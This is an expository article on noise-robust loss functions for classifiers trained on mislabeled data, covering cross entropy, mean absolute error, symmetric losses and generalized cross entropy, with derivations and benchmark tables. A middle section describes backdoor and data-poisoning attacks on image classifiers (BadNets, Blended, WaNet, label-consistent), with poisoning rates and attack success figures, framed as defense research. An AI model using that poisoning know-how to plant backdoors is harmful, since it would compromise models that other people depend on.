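# Noise-Robust Loss Functions and Their Use in Training on Possibly Poisoned Data

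## Wrong labels, poisoned labels and how networks memorize them

A noise-robust loss function is a formula for training classifiers on data in which some labels are wrong. Each training sample pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that names its class. The loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Under the standard loss, cross entropy, a large network eventually fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, which makes it less accurate on new inputs. Noise-robust losses change the formula so that wrong labels harm accuracy less.

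*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), reports that the share of wrong labels ranges from 8.0% to 38.5% across the real datasets for which figures exist. Some wrong labels come from crowd workers, some from the text around an image on the web, and some from cases that even experts get wrong. People can also mislabel data deliberately. An attacker who slips altered samples into a training set can plant a hidden behavior in the trained network. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) used a loss from label-noise research as one part of a defense against this.

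### From scores to a loss

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The label probability, p_y, is the probability the network assigns to the label attached to the sample, whether that label is right or wrong. Cross entropy (CE) is the negative natural logarithm of p_y, −log p_y. It is zero when p_y is one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

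Training needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) rewrites the loss −log p_y as −z_y plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exp(z_k). Differentiating this gives p_y − 1 for the labeled class and p_k for every other class, as stated in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019). Each training step moves the logits against the gradient, which raises the labeled class's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to that class's current probability.

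Suppose a network partway through training on ten classes is given a photograph of a cat. It outputs a logit of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.780 for cat, 0.106 for dog and 0.014 for each of the rest. The table compares what happens when the photograph is labeled "cat" and when someone has mistakenly labeled it "ship".

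| | Label "cat" (right) | Label "ship" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability p_y | 0.780 | 0.014 |
| Cross entropy | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Gradient on the cat logit | −0.220 | +0.780 |
| Gradient on the ship logit | +0.014 | −0.986 |
| Gradient on the dog logit | +0.106 | +0.106 |
| Gradient on each of the other seven | +0.014 | +0.014 |

The wrong label produces a loss 17 times as large as the right label would, and a gradient on its own logit about four and a half times as large. The difference is greater still for the slope of −log p_y with respect to p_y, which is −1/p_y, or about −1.3 for the right label and −70 for the wrong one. Giving larger gradients to samples the network gets wrong is sensible when the labels are correct, because those are the samples it still has to learn. When some labels are wrong, the mislabeled samples get the largest updates.

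### Kinds of label noise

Researchers usually add wrong labels to a clean dataset so that they know which ones are wrong, and the result depends a good deal on how they add them. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) classifies the three usual noise models by what the noise rate depends on.

Symmetric noise gives every sample the same probability η of being mislabeled, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. At η = 40% with ten classes, 60% of cats keep the label "cat" and each wrong class receives about 4.4% of them. The true class remains the most common label as long as η is below 1 − 1/K, which is 90% with ten classes. The same bound appears in the theorem on noise-tolerant losses.

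In asymmetric noise, the rates depend on the true class and the wrong class, but not on the individual input. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people mistake for a cat more readily than for a fish. In pair noise, the strictest version, all the wrong labels of a class go to one other class. This is harder at the same nominal rate, because at 50% the wrong label is already as common as the right one.

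With input-dependent noise, the noise rate varies between inputs, so a blurry photo of a dog is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. This is the most realistic of the three types, but Song and colleagues note that researchers have studied it least because it is hard to model.

Published noise rates are not always comparable, because some authors draw the replacement label from all K classes, including the true one, while others draw it only from the wrong classes. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, distinguish the two conventions. With ten classes, a nominal noise rate of 40% under the all-classes convention makes only about 36% of labels wrong.

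### What networks do with wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues started the modern discussion with a result that surprised them, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained ordinary image networks without adjusting any settings. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, the network still fitted 95.20% of the labels. When random labels replaced only some of the true ones, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, and test error climbed toward 90% as the random share grew. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, did not prevent any of this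 in Inception, although it did keep another network, AlexNet, from converging on random labels.

A network of ordinary size can memorize every wrong label in its training set, but robust losses can still help because of the order in which it learns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the networks fit the noise. They interpret this as evidence that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many samples and then fit the exceptions. They also found that some regularizers, especially dropout, which switches off random units during training, limit how much the network fits the exceptions with little harm to its learning of the simple patterns.

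Arpit and colleagues defined memorization as whatever networks do when trained on noise. For label noise, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as fitting individual wrong labels that no general pattern explains. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tracks this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped by following only the wrongly labeled training samples. At each stage of training, it sorts them into those the network assigns to their true class, those it assigns to the wrong label they were given (memorized), and those it assigns to neither.

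The same order appears in data other than photographs. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with false answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the falsified problems, though they had never seen those sums in training. They began to reproduce the false answers only later, and by the end they reproduced nearly all of them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes theoretically how strongly a small network learns the common signal and how strongly it learns the peculiarities of single samples. On mislabeled samples, the learning of peculiarities gradually overtakes the learning of the common signal.

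Networks can also learn the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the right ones, across several optimizers and in both small and large networks. They saw the same thing on MNIST with a three-layer network. All these runs used full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. Liu and Lu's explanation is that wrong labels can then receive a larger signal per sample, which fits the gradients in the table above. The gap in speed was modest and confined to the start of training, and image classifiers normally train on small random batches, so I would still expect them to learn the right labels first. But the results do mean that the order depends on the training method as well as on the network.

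When a network follows the usual order and learns correctly labeled samples before mislabeled ones, the samples with a small loss partway through training are mostly correctly labeled. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this the small-loss hypothesis and describes it as a cornerstone of many methods for noisy labels. A loss function that delays memorization of wrong labels keeps the two groups distinguishable for longer.

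### Backdoor attacks

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a network makes it output a chosen class, the target label, when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the network works normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a classifier for US street signs that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so testing on them would have given a user little reason to suspect a backdoor.

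In that scenario the attacker does the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that altering the data can be enough. About 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90% against a face-recognition system, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training samples the attacker has altered, was below 0.01%.

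Poisoning comes in two variants. In a poison-label attack (other authors say "dirty-label") the altered samples come from other classes and the attacker changes their labels to the target label. In a clean-label attack the altered samples already belong to the target class and keep their correct labels, so a person comparing images with labels finds nothing amiss. Four attacks serve as standard tests:

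- BadNets is a poison-label attack whose trigger is a small visible patch.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, is a poison-label attack whose trigger is a second picture or noise pattern mixed faintly into the whole image.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced in *WaNet*, is a poison-label attack that adds nothing to the image and uses a slight, smooth warping of it as the trigger.
- The label-consistent attack, from Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, is a clean-label attack that makes images of the target class harder to recognize, so that the network comes to rely on the trigger.

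The last of these attacks needs its extra step. When Tsipras and colleagues left it out and only added a trigger to correctly labeled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with 25% poisoning, it succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The network could recognize the poisoned images by their ordinary features, so it had little need to rely on the trigger.

### The defender's position

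Huang and colleagues define a threat model that is relevant to training with a robust loss. The attacker may change the training data in any way but cannot change the network's design, the loss or the training procedure. The defender controls all of those but cannot trust the data and has no separate set of samples known to be clean, which many other defenses need. Anyone who trains on data collected by a third party is in this position. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several other ways to insert a backdoor, including tampering with a finished network's weights, which a training loss cannot prevent.

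Two numbers measure the outcome. Benign accuracy (BA) is the accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target label, counting only inputs whose true class is a different one; without that restriction, correct answers on the target class would pass for successes of the attack. A defender wants BA high and ASR low. With no defense at all, a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained by Huang and colleagues on poisoned CIFAR-10 gave these results:

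| Attack | Poisoning rate | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 94.92 | 100 |
| Blended | 5% | 94.14 | 98.25 |
| WaNet | 5% | 94.29 | 98.64 |
| Label-consistent | 2.5% | 94.82 | 99.19 |

The label-consistent rate looks low, but all of its altered images sit in one class, where they make up a quarter of the samples.

### A mislabeled sample and a poisoned one

Suppose an attacker puts a small patch on the cat photograph from the earlier example and labels it "ship". A network that has not yet learned anything about the patch treats this image like the mislabeled cat, giving the label a probability near 0.014 and a loss near 4.25. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute losses for a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned in the standard way. The poisoned images tended to have high loss, as mislabeled ones do. About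 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random draw of 300 would be expected to contain fewer than one.

Cats accidentally labeled "ship" share no feature that distinguishes them from other cats, so a network has to fit them one at a time, and what it learns does not help on other images. Baygorrea and Gomes measured this on MNIST. As memorization proceeded, the information about wrong labels in a network's predictions rose on the training set but stayed near zero on held-out samples with freshly drawn wrong labels. At a 5% poisoning rate, by contrast, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images have the same kind of trigger and the same label, so a network can learn that the trigger predicts the label, much as it learns that pointed ears predict the label "cat". The rule also works on new images, as an ASR near 100% shows.

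A poison-label attack is an extreme case of input-dependent label noise. The noise rate is 100% for images that carry the trigger and come from classes other than the attacker's target, and zero for all other images. This is very different from symmetric noise, for which robust losses have their strongest guarantees. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples have correct labels, so a loss's protection against wrong labels has no obvious application to them.

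## The symmetry condition that makes a loss tolerant of label noise

Under cross entropy, mislabeled samples produce the largest updates. The best-known guarantee against label noise concerns the classifier that minimizes the loss, rather than the updates. It gives a condition on the loss under which the same classifier has the lowest average loss on both correct and noisy labels.

The risk of a classifier f is its average loss over the distribution of samples. R(f) is the clean risk, with correct labels, and R_η(f) is the noisy risk, with a share η of the labels wrong. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) defines a learning method as noise tolerant if the classifiers it learns from clean and from noisy data are equally accurate on clean data. A loss has this property whenever the classifier that minimizes the clean risk also minimizes the noisy risk.

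Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a sufficient condition for any number of classes. They call a loss L symmetric if its values, summed over all K possible labels, give the same constant C for every prediction:

L(f(x), 1) + … + L(f(x), K) = C

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is written as one for the labeled class and zero for every other class. The labeled class contributes 1 − p_y, and the other classes contribute their total probability, which is also 1 − p_y, so MAE equals 2(1 − p_y). Some authors drop the factor of 2. Because the probabilities add up to one, summing MAE over all K possible labels always gives 2K − 2, or 18 with ten classes. Half of MAE is the chance of a wrong answer if one draws the class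 at random from the network's probabilities, so it is a smooth stand-in for the error rate.

Cross entropy fails the symmetry condition because its sum over the ten labels changes with the prediction. The sum is 36.5 for the prediction on the cat photograph from the earlier example and 23.0 for a prediction of 10% for every class. Cross entropy also has no upper limit, so one sample can outweigh many others if the model gives its label a probability near zero, whereas MAE never exceeds 2.

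### The proof, and ten classes at 40% noise

Under symmetric noise the proof takes four steps.

1. A sample with true label y keeps that label with probability 1 − η and receives each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(K − 1). Its expected loss is therefore (1 − η) L(f(x), y) plus η/(K − 1) times the sum of the losses for the wrong labels.
2. By the symmetry condition, the losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L(f(x), y).
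3. Substituting this and collecting terms gives (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(f(x), y) + ηC/(K − 1).
4. Averaging over all samples gives R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f) + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every classifier, and the factor in front of R(f) is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. Noise below that rate shifts the risks and shrinks the differences between them but doesn't change their order, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. At η = (K − 1)/K, all labels are equally likely and the factor is zero. Above that rate, the factor is negative and the order reverses.

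With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 5/9, and the constant for MAE is 0.4 × 18/9 = 0.8. The table applies these values to four possible predictions for a photograph of a cat.

| Prediction | MAE, correct label | MAE, expected with noise | CE, correct label | CE, expected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, the rest spread evenly | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.73 |
| 78% cat (the earlier example) | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
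| 60% cat, 4.4% for each other class | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| 10% for every class | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

MAE ranks the four predictions the same way with and without noise. Under cross entropy, noise moves the most confident prediction from best to worst, and the third row, which matches the noisy label frequencies, becomes the best.

"Cat" is still the most probable class in that row. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that symmetric noise below the same limit never changes which class is most probable. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, cross entropy would therefore lose no accuracy either, so the theorem alone is a weaker argument for MAE than it appears.

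Symmetry matters more when the choice of classifiers is limited, because the identity in step 4 holds for each classifier separately. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) recalls a two-class result by Long and Servedio about a large family of convex losses that includes the two-class form of cross entropy. On some data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, any amount of symmetric noise can reduce linear classifiers that minimize one of these losses to random guessing. Symmetric losses avoid this. The paper also proves that, with two classes, symmetry is necessary and sufficient for the noise to preserve the ranking of all classifiers, not only the identity of the best.

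### Asymmetric and input-dependent noise

Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to asymmetric noise under three further conditions:

- The loss must lie between 0 and C/(K − 1). For MAE that range is 0 to 2, so it qualifies.
- In every class, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong label.
- The best classifier must have a clean risk of zero.

The proof rewrites the noisy risk as a constant minus a weighted sum of the losses for the wrong labels. The second condition makes all the weights positive, so the noisy risk is lowest when each of those losses is as large as the first condition allows. A classifier with zero clean risk already reaches this minimum.

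Without the third condition, the guarantee can fail. Suppose some blurry photographs are cats 60% of the time and dogs 40% of the time, and annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but never label dogs as cats. "Cat" is still the most common label for cats, but 36% of the blurry photographs are labeled "cat" and 64% "dog", so the best prediction for them under MAE switches from cat to dog.

Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-risk condition "restrictive". It requires that the input always determines the class, and that the network gives that class a probability of one, which a softmax with finite logits can only approach. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on real labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, for which they paid online workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10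 image, and all three agreed on only 60.27% of the images. Some CIFAR-100 images had more than one correct label. I don't expect the zero-risk condition to hold exactly on any natural image dataset.

The condition on label frequencies holds more often. In the CIFAR-10 relabeling, workers confused trucks and automobiles the most, mistaking one for the other about 25–30% of the time, so the correct label should still be the most common. In CIFAR-100, where 40.20% of the new labels were wrong, the most common label was wrong for at least three classes (pine tree, shrew and streetcar). The theorem requires the condition to hold in every class, so one exception voids the guarantee, although the damage may be limited to the classes concerned.

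Wei and colleagues also found that human errors depend on the image as well as its class, which neither theorem covers. Ghosh and colleagues cover one such case, in which the noise rate varies between inputs but the wrong labels are still spread evenly. MAE is again tolerant if the clean risk can reach zero and the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K for every input. If the lowest possible clean risk is ρ > 0, the classifier that minimizes the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. With ten classes, this bound is 1.8ρ when η_max is 40% and 9ρ when it is 80%. The result also does not cover poison-label attacks, because their noise rate is 100% on triggered images.

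Experiments with asymmetric noise have given conflicting results. Ghosh and colleagues drew random noise rates that satisfied the frequency condition, and on CIFAR-10 MAE reached 61.4% accuracy against 49.0% for cross entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead moved 40% of labels to similar classes. The correct label was still the most common, but MAE reached only 58.72% against 75.43% for cross entropy. Evidently, the frequency condition alone can't predict which loss will do better.

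### Global minima and what training reaches

Even for symmetric noise, the theorem concerns the classifier with the lowest risk over the whole distribution. But training lowers the average loss on a finite set of samples, in which each photograph has one fixed label. If a network is large enough to memorize all of those labels, including the wrong ones, doing so brings its MAE on the training set to zero, which is the global minimum of the training loss.

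Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this result for finite samples. Its error bound shrinks as the number of samples grows relative to the VC dimension, a measure of how many samples a family of classifiers can fit under any labeling. The bound is nearly useless for networks that can fit 50,000 random labels.

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether MAE prevents memorization by training networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits with up to 50% symmetric noise. Starting from random weights, the networks trained with MAE kept a high test accuracy, while those trained with cross entropy memorized the noise. They then started MAE training from the weights reached after 500 epochs (passes through the training set) of cross-entropy training. These networks also overfit the wrong labels, and reached a lower MAE on the training set than the randomly started ones. The randomly started networks must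 therefore have stopped in local minima, which the theorem does not cover. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, found that networks trained with MAE for a long time at a constant learning rate also overfit noisy MNIST labels, with no special starting point.

The size of the updates more likely protects a network trained with MAE. The gradient of MAE on the logits is the gradient of cross entropy multiplied by 2p_y. For the cat photograph, the gradient on the labeled class's logit is −0.343 with the right label, "cat", and −0.028 with the wrong label, "ship". The right label has about 12 times the effect of the wrong one, whereas under cross entropy the wrong label has the larger effect. When the network is confident that a sample belongs to a class other than its label, the sample hardly changes the weights, so the network takes a long time to memorize it.

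This protection is partial. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, MAE and cross entropy both reached 78.1% accuracy on clean labels. At 60% symmetric noise, MAE fell to 53.3% and cross entropy to 30.8%. With ten classes, the theorem holds for noise rates below 90%, so a network that found the true minimizer of MAE would have lost no accuracy. Squared error, which is bounded but not symmetric, reached 52.6%, close to MAE, though on several text datasets it did no better than cross entropy.

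MAE also makes the network's probabilities less informative. The prediction that minimizes MAE puts all the probability on the most common label, even where the true class is uncertain. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no symmetric loss guarantees calibrated probabilities, which match how often the network is right. Cross entropy doesn't guarantee them either when labels are noisy.

### Why mean absolute error trains slowly

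The small gradients that limit the influence of wrong labels also limit the influence of correct labels that the network has not yet learned. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured this effect on clean data. On CIFAR-100, a residual network trained with MAE peaked at 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while the same kind of network trained with cross entropy reached 39.92% after 7 epochs.

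Zhang and Sabuncu attribute this to the slope of the loss with respect to p_y. MAE lacks the factor 1/p_y that makes cross entropy emphasize difficult samples, so in their view it treats every sample equally. Ou and Zhang object that this analysis leaves out the softmax. Including it makes the weight of a sample under MAE proportional to p_y(1 − p_y), which is largest for samples of medium difficulty and close to zero for very easy and very hard ones.

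Their account better explains why the number of classes matters so much. An untrained network gives each class a probability of roughly 1/K, so at the start the gradient of MAE is smaller than that of cross entropy by a factor of about K/2, which is 5 with ten classes and 50 with a hundred. On clean CIFAR-10, Ou and Zhang measured a test accuracy of 91.93% for MAE and 92.96% for cross entropy. On clean CIFAR-100, MAE fell to 9.85%, against 71.02% for cross entropy. MAE was underfitting, since it reached only 10.32% even on the training set.

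They then stretched the weighting curve so that samples start with a reasonable weight whatever the number of classes. The modified MAE reached 70.97% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 and 60.57% with 40% symmetric noise. A published result for cross entropy at that noise level is 39.92%. With more than two classes, the modified loss is no longer symmetric, so the theorem does not cover it. It still resists noise, which suggests that the weighting of samples matters more in practice than exact symmetry.

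### Extracting a symmetric loss from any other

In 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues published a general way to obtain symmetric losses. They prove that every multi-class loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a class-insensitive term, which depends on the prediction but not on the label. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all labels:

L_sym(z, y) = L(z, y) − (L(z, 1) + … + L(z, K))/K

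This sums to zero over all labels, so it is symmetric. The split is also unique up to constants. If there were two splits, the difference between their symmetric parts would be both symmetric and class-insensitive. Class-insensitivity means the difference has the same value for every label, and symmetry means K times that value is constant, so the difference is constant.

The split also explains how noise affects cross entropy. Symmetric noise multiplies the risk from the symmetric part by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and leaves the class-insensitive part, which penalizes confident predictions, unchanged. At 40% noise with ten classes, the symmetric part, which depends on the labels, shrinks to five ninths of its size. The penalty on confidence then has relatively more weight, which is why the 60% prediction did best in the table.

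In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) reach the same formula, up to a constant factor, by subtracting from the loss its average over the other K − 1 labels. Dividing a loss by its sum over all labels also makes it symmetric.

Applied to squared error, symmetrization gives MAE up to scale. Applied to cross entropy, it removes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and leaves a linear function of the logits, the multi-class unhinged loss:

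−z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K

With ten classes, the loss's gradient is −0.9 on the labeled class's logit and +0.1 on each of the others, whatever the network predicts. A mislabeled sample therefore produces a logit gradient of the same size as a correctly labeled one, and correctly labeled samples keep affecting training after the network has learned them. The loss has no lower limit because larger logits can always reduce it, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the vector of logits to a fixed length.

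They proved that, up to scale and an added constant, this is the only nonconstant convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases when the labeled class's logit rises. By symmetry, the loss for one label equals a constant minus the sum of the losses for all the others. If every loss is convex, that difference is concave, so each loss is both convex and concave, and therefore linear apart from a constant. Equal treatment of the classes then fixes the coefficients. van Rooyen and colleagues had proved the two-class case in 2015. The loss is convex only in the logits, so training a deep network with it is still a non-convex problem.

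Near the point where all logits are equal, MAE in the form 1 − p_y behaves like the unhinged loss divided by K, which is the slow start again. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore multiply it by K and mix it with the unhinged loss:

α-MAE = (1 − α)(−z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K) + αK(1 − p_y)

Their other new loss, SGCE, is the symmetric part of generalized cross entropy, (1 − p_y^q)/q. It runs from the unhinged loss as q approaches 0 to MAE at q = 1. Their test accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, are:

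| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 77.25 | 47.75 | 14.74 | 45.49 |
| MAE | 16.74 | 7.29 | 2.42 | 5.62 |
| Unhinged | 74.65 | 59.90 | 20.97 | 42.56 |
| SGCE | 74.62 | 63.48 | 31.56 | 41.05 |
| α-MAE | 73.96 | 65.90 | 29.89 | 42.04 |

The three new losses avoid most of MAE's underfitting and clearly beat cross entropy under symmetric noise, but all three fall slightly behind cross entropy at 40% asymmetric noise. That last result depends heavily on the training schedule, which lowered the learning rate gradually in these runs. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the rate constant for the first 95% of training and then divided it by ten, accuracy at 40% asymmetric noise rose from 42.56% to 64.84% with the unhinged loss, but only to 49.08% with cross entropy. On the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-100, where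 the theorem's conditions fail, α-MAE reached 59.41% accuracy, against 56.37% for the best older robust loss in the comparison.

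## Generalized cross entropy

Cross entropy trains quickly but fits wrong labels, while MAE resists wrong labels but trains slowly. In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a family of losses that runs from one to the other, generalized cross entropy (GCE):

L_q = (1 − p_y^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1

The user chooses the exponent q before training. At q = 1 the loss is 1 − p_y, which is half of MAE. As q approaches 0, p_y^q = exp(q log p_y) is close to 1 + q log p_y, so the loss (1 − p_y^q)/q approaches −log p_y, which is cross entropy.

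For any q above 0, the loss is at most 1/q, which it reaches when p_y is zero. At q = 0.7, which Zhang and Sabuncu used in their main experiments, this limit is about 1.43. Outside image classification, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) applies the formula to the probability of each token when fine-tuning language models.

### The gradient

The slope of GCE with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q−1), which equals p_y^q times −1/p_y, the slope of cross entropy. The softmax adds the same further factor to both, so on every logit:

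gradient of GCE = p_y^q × gradient of cross entropy

The table shows this for the cat photograph from the earlier example. The network gives the photograph a probability of 0.780 for "cat" and 0.014 for "ship". The gradients are with respect to the labeled class's logit.

| q | Loss, label "cat" | Loss, label "ship" | Gradient, label "cat" | Gradient, label "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (CE) | 0.25 | 4.25 | −0.220 | −0.986 |
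| 0.3 | 0.24 | 2.40 | −0.204 | −0.276 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.36 | −0.185 | −0.050 |
| 1 (half of MAE) | 0.22 | 0.99 | −0.172 | −0.014 |

Raising q hardly changes the effect of the right label but greatly reduces that of the wrong one. The two effects are equal when q is about 0.38, and at q = 0.7 the right label has nearly four times the effect of the wrong one.

A network that has learned what cats look like gives "ship" a low probability for this photograph. The label probability is then a rough measure of how believable the label is, and GCE scales the sample's update by a power of that probability. As with MAE, this also shrinks the updates for correct labels that the network has not learned yet.

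The effect is greatest at the start of training, when p_y is roughly 1/K and the factor p_y^q is about K^(−q). At q = 0.7, the factor is about 0.20 with ten classes and 0.04 with a hundred. At q = 1, the MAE case, it would be about 0.10 and 0.01, so GCE still starts slowly, but less slowly than MAE.

### How far noise can shift the minimum

GCE is symmetric only at q = 1. For smaller q, its sum over all K labels depends on the prediction, but Zhang and Sabuncu show that it stays within fixed limits:

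(K − K^(1−q))/q ≤ L_q(f(x), 1) + … + L_q(f(x), K) ≤ (K − 1)/q

The sum of the loss over all classes is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability and highest when it puts all the probability on one class. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum lies between 11.44 and 12.86. For cross entropy, the sum is at least 23.0 and has no upper limit.

These limits lead to a weaker form of the noise-tolerance theorem. The term that was constant in its proof now varies between classifiers, but by no more than η/(K − 1) times the distance between the two limits. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest clean risk and f̂ the one with the lowest risk under symmetric noise. Then, for η below (K − 1)/K:

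0 ≤ R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK))

For ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, K^(1−q) is 1.995, so the bound is 0.4 × 0.995 / (0.7 × 5) = 0.114. The next table gives the bound for other values of q, along with the prediction that minimizes the expected loss for a photograph that is certainly a cat.

| q | Bound on excess clean risk | Bound as a share of the maximum loss | Best probability for "cat" |
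|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.55 | 56% | 66.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 32% | 82.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 17% | 95.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.114 | 8% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 2% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the best classifier has a clean risk of zero, a bound of 0.114 guarantees only that the error rate is below 23%. GCE is never smaller than 1 − p_y, and p_y is at most one half for a misclassified sample, so each misclassified sample has a loss of at least 0.5. At 80% noise the bound rises to 1.14, which is about the loss of a uniform guess, so it guarantees almost nothing.

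The last column follows from a formula in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026), in which the best probability for each class is proportional to the frequency of its label raised to the power 1/(1 − q). At 40% noise, cross entropy reproduces the label frequencies of 60% for "cat" and 4.4% for each other class, whereas GCE at q = 0.7 raises their ratio of 13.5 to the power 3.3 and gives "cat" 99.8%. The excess clean risk is then about 0.0015, far below the bound. This assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible network, in which case cross entropy would pick the right class too.

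GCE is not fully noise tolerant when q is below 1, because the best prediction never reaches 100%. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves this and proposes a correction that replaces p_y with p_y + a, for a positive constant a, and rescales the loss to be zero at p_y = 1. If a is large enough for the noise rate, the best prediction puts all probability on the most common label. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, the shifted loss reached 76.49% accuracy, compared with 67.70% for GCE, but it was slightly less accurate on clean labels.

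Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, also object that GCE still gives too much weight to samples that are probably mislabeled, because its slope, like that of cross entropy, goes to infinity as p_y approaches zero. The slope with respect to p_y does go to infinity, which explains why the best prediction stops short of 100%. But the softmax more than cancels that slope, so the gradient on the logits goes to zero, as the "ship" column above shows, and the updates do not become large.

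Zhang and Sabuncu's guarantee is even weaker for asymmetric noise. It requires the same zero-risk and label-frequency conditions as the MAE theorem, and it limits only how much worse f* can be than f̂ on the noisy labels.

### Truncation and pruning

Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, which holds the loss constant for samples whose label probability is at or below a threshold k:

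- if p_y is above k, the loss is (1 − p_y^q)/q, as before;
- if p_y is at most k, the loss is (1 − k^q)/q.

A constant loss has a gradient of zero, so a sample below the threshold k has no effect on training. "Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" sets k to 0.5. With q = 0.7, the constant is 0.55, and the cat photograph affects training if it is labeled "cat" but not if it is labeled "ship".

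Truncation also brings the loss closer to symmetry. With ten classes and these settings, the sum of the loss over all labels varies by 0.55 instead of 1.42. Only one class can have a probability above the threshold of 0.5, so the expected loss is lowest when the most common label gets a probability of one, which is also the best prediction under MAE.

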